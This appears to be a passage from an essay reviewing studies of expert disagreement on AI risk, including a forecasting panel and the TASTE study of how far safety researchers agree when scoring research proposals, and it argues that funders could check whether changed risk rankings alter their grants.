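A journal version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), came out in Risk Analysis that December. The small changes in belief it found are not unusual for adversarial collaboration. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars who had taken part in such projects on various subjects described whether their beliefs had changed. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Several in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, though neither side had conceded.

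The institute now runs a panel of AI experts who make new forecasts at regular intervals. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported the panel's first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The panel's ninth wave, which the institute describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, comes closest to covering threats separately. Its questions concerned the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, from any source and from AI directly, as well as smaller disasters involving AI, losses from cybercrime, and large countries becoming less democratic. The answers can't be combined into a ranking because they measure harm in different units and because the catastrophe question does not separate deaths caused by an AI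 that seized power from deaths caused by people misusing one.

### Do experts agree about which work is better?

Even people with identical rankings might choose different projects. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives some idea of how often safety researchers agree on this choice. Its aim was to find out whether AI models could judge research proposals, which required human judgements for comparison.

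Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each prompt. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of a researcher from the other pair only 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% before discussion to 68% after it. The samples are small, but discussion seems to have helped mainly by showing which judgements deserved confidence.

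Baig and colleagues then restricted the test to comparisons where one researcher had strong confidence in both scores after discussion and the scores differed by at least two points. They also limited each proposal to ten comparisons, which left 92. The label on each comparison is that one researcher's preference.

The 77% reported as expert human performance is how often other researchers' scores agreed with the label, on the 85 comparisons where those scores were not tied. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the calculation compares one person's score for the first with another's for the second. The figure therefore measures agreement with a confident colleague on cases chosen for being clear. Nobody carried out the projects to see which was better. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, and four supplied none, so the figure mostly shows how often the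 others agreed with those two.

The researchers had about six minutes per proposal before the discussion. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement thought that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The best model matched the labels 60% of the time, which is a poor sign for plans to let AI choose the direction of safety research.

An AI model sorted the recorded discussions by the cause of each disagreement:

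| Cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise or how future AI will behave | 23% |
| Different views of importance, tractability and novelty, or of how to combine them | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer its prompt | 5% |
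| Other | 19% |

The second row includes disagreements about risk rankings, but it combines importance with tractability, which are the most important things to separate in a streetlight charge. The first row could affect either. At least 28% came from the wording of the proposals and prompts, and a short conversation should clear up most of that.

All the proposals were for four-month projects of the kind Anthropic gives its research fellows, such as testing ways to contain a misaligned AI. None compared a theory of agents with an experiment on a language model. Wentworth would probably say all 135 were under the streetlight. If researchers who do this kind of work agree so little about which of its projects are good, a critic can't assume that these researchers share a ranking, and defenders can't appeal to a consensus that their work is valuable.

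### The same number for different reasons

Suppose two researchers both attribute 40% of the risk to sudden failure. One expects AI's abilities to jump, while the other expects steady progress but thinks companies will ignore the warnings until it is too late. A year of smooth progress should lower the first researcher's estimate but not change the second's. A survey that collected only the 40% figures would have recorded agreement, and nobody could use it to predict how either researcher would revise their estimate after that year.

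Researchers can also collect reasons. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words that panel members wrote to explain their forecasts. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, agreed that numerical questions force experts to be concrete, but wanted an open question about other considerations that might matter. The 2020 survey supports that request, since its "other" option drew more probability than any scenario it listed.

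A single percentage also doesn't show how uncertain a person is. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. One side certainly has a star and three others might, so the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. A researcher could similarly say that sudden failure makes up at least 10% of the risk and possibly as much as 60%. That range includes the critic's switching point of 40%, so the researcher's ranking wouldn't settle which project to fund. The 2020 respondents, whose median confidence was 2 out of 6, may have been similarly uncertain when they wrote down a single figure.

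None of these studies reports whether anyone changed what they worked on. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration doubted that the number mattered much for policy, because a 1% chance and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die warrant the same response. That may be true when deciding whether to act, but a funder choosing between theory and oversight still needs to know what share of the risk each addresses.

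A funder could easily test whether a change in the ranking changes its spending. Its staff would write down, before and after a debate, the share of the risk they assign to each threat and the fraction of each threat they expect each project to remove. The funder would then compare these answers with its grants. If the staff's share for sudden failure fell from 70% to 30% and the same projects still got the money, something other than the ranking must have decided the grants.
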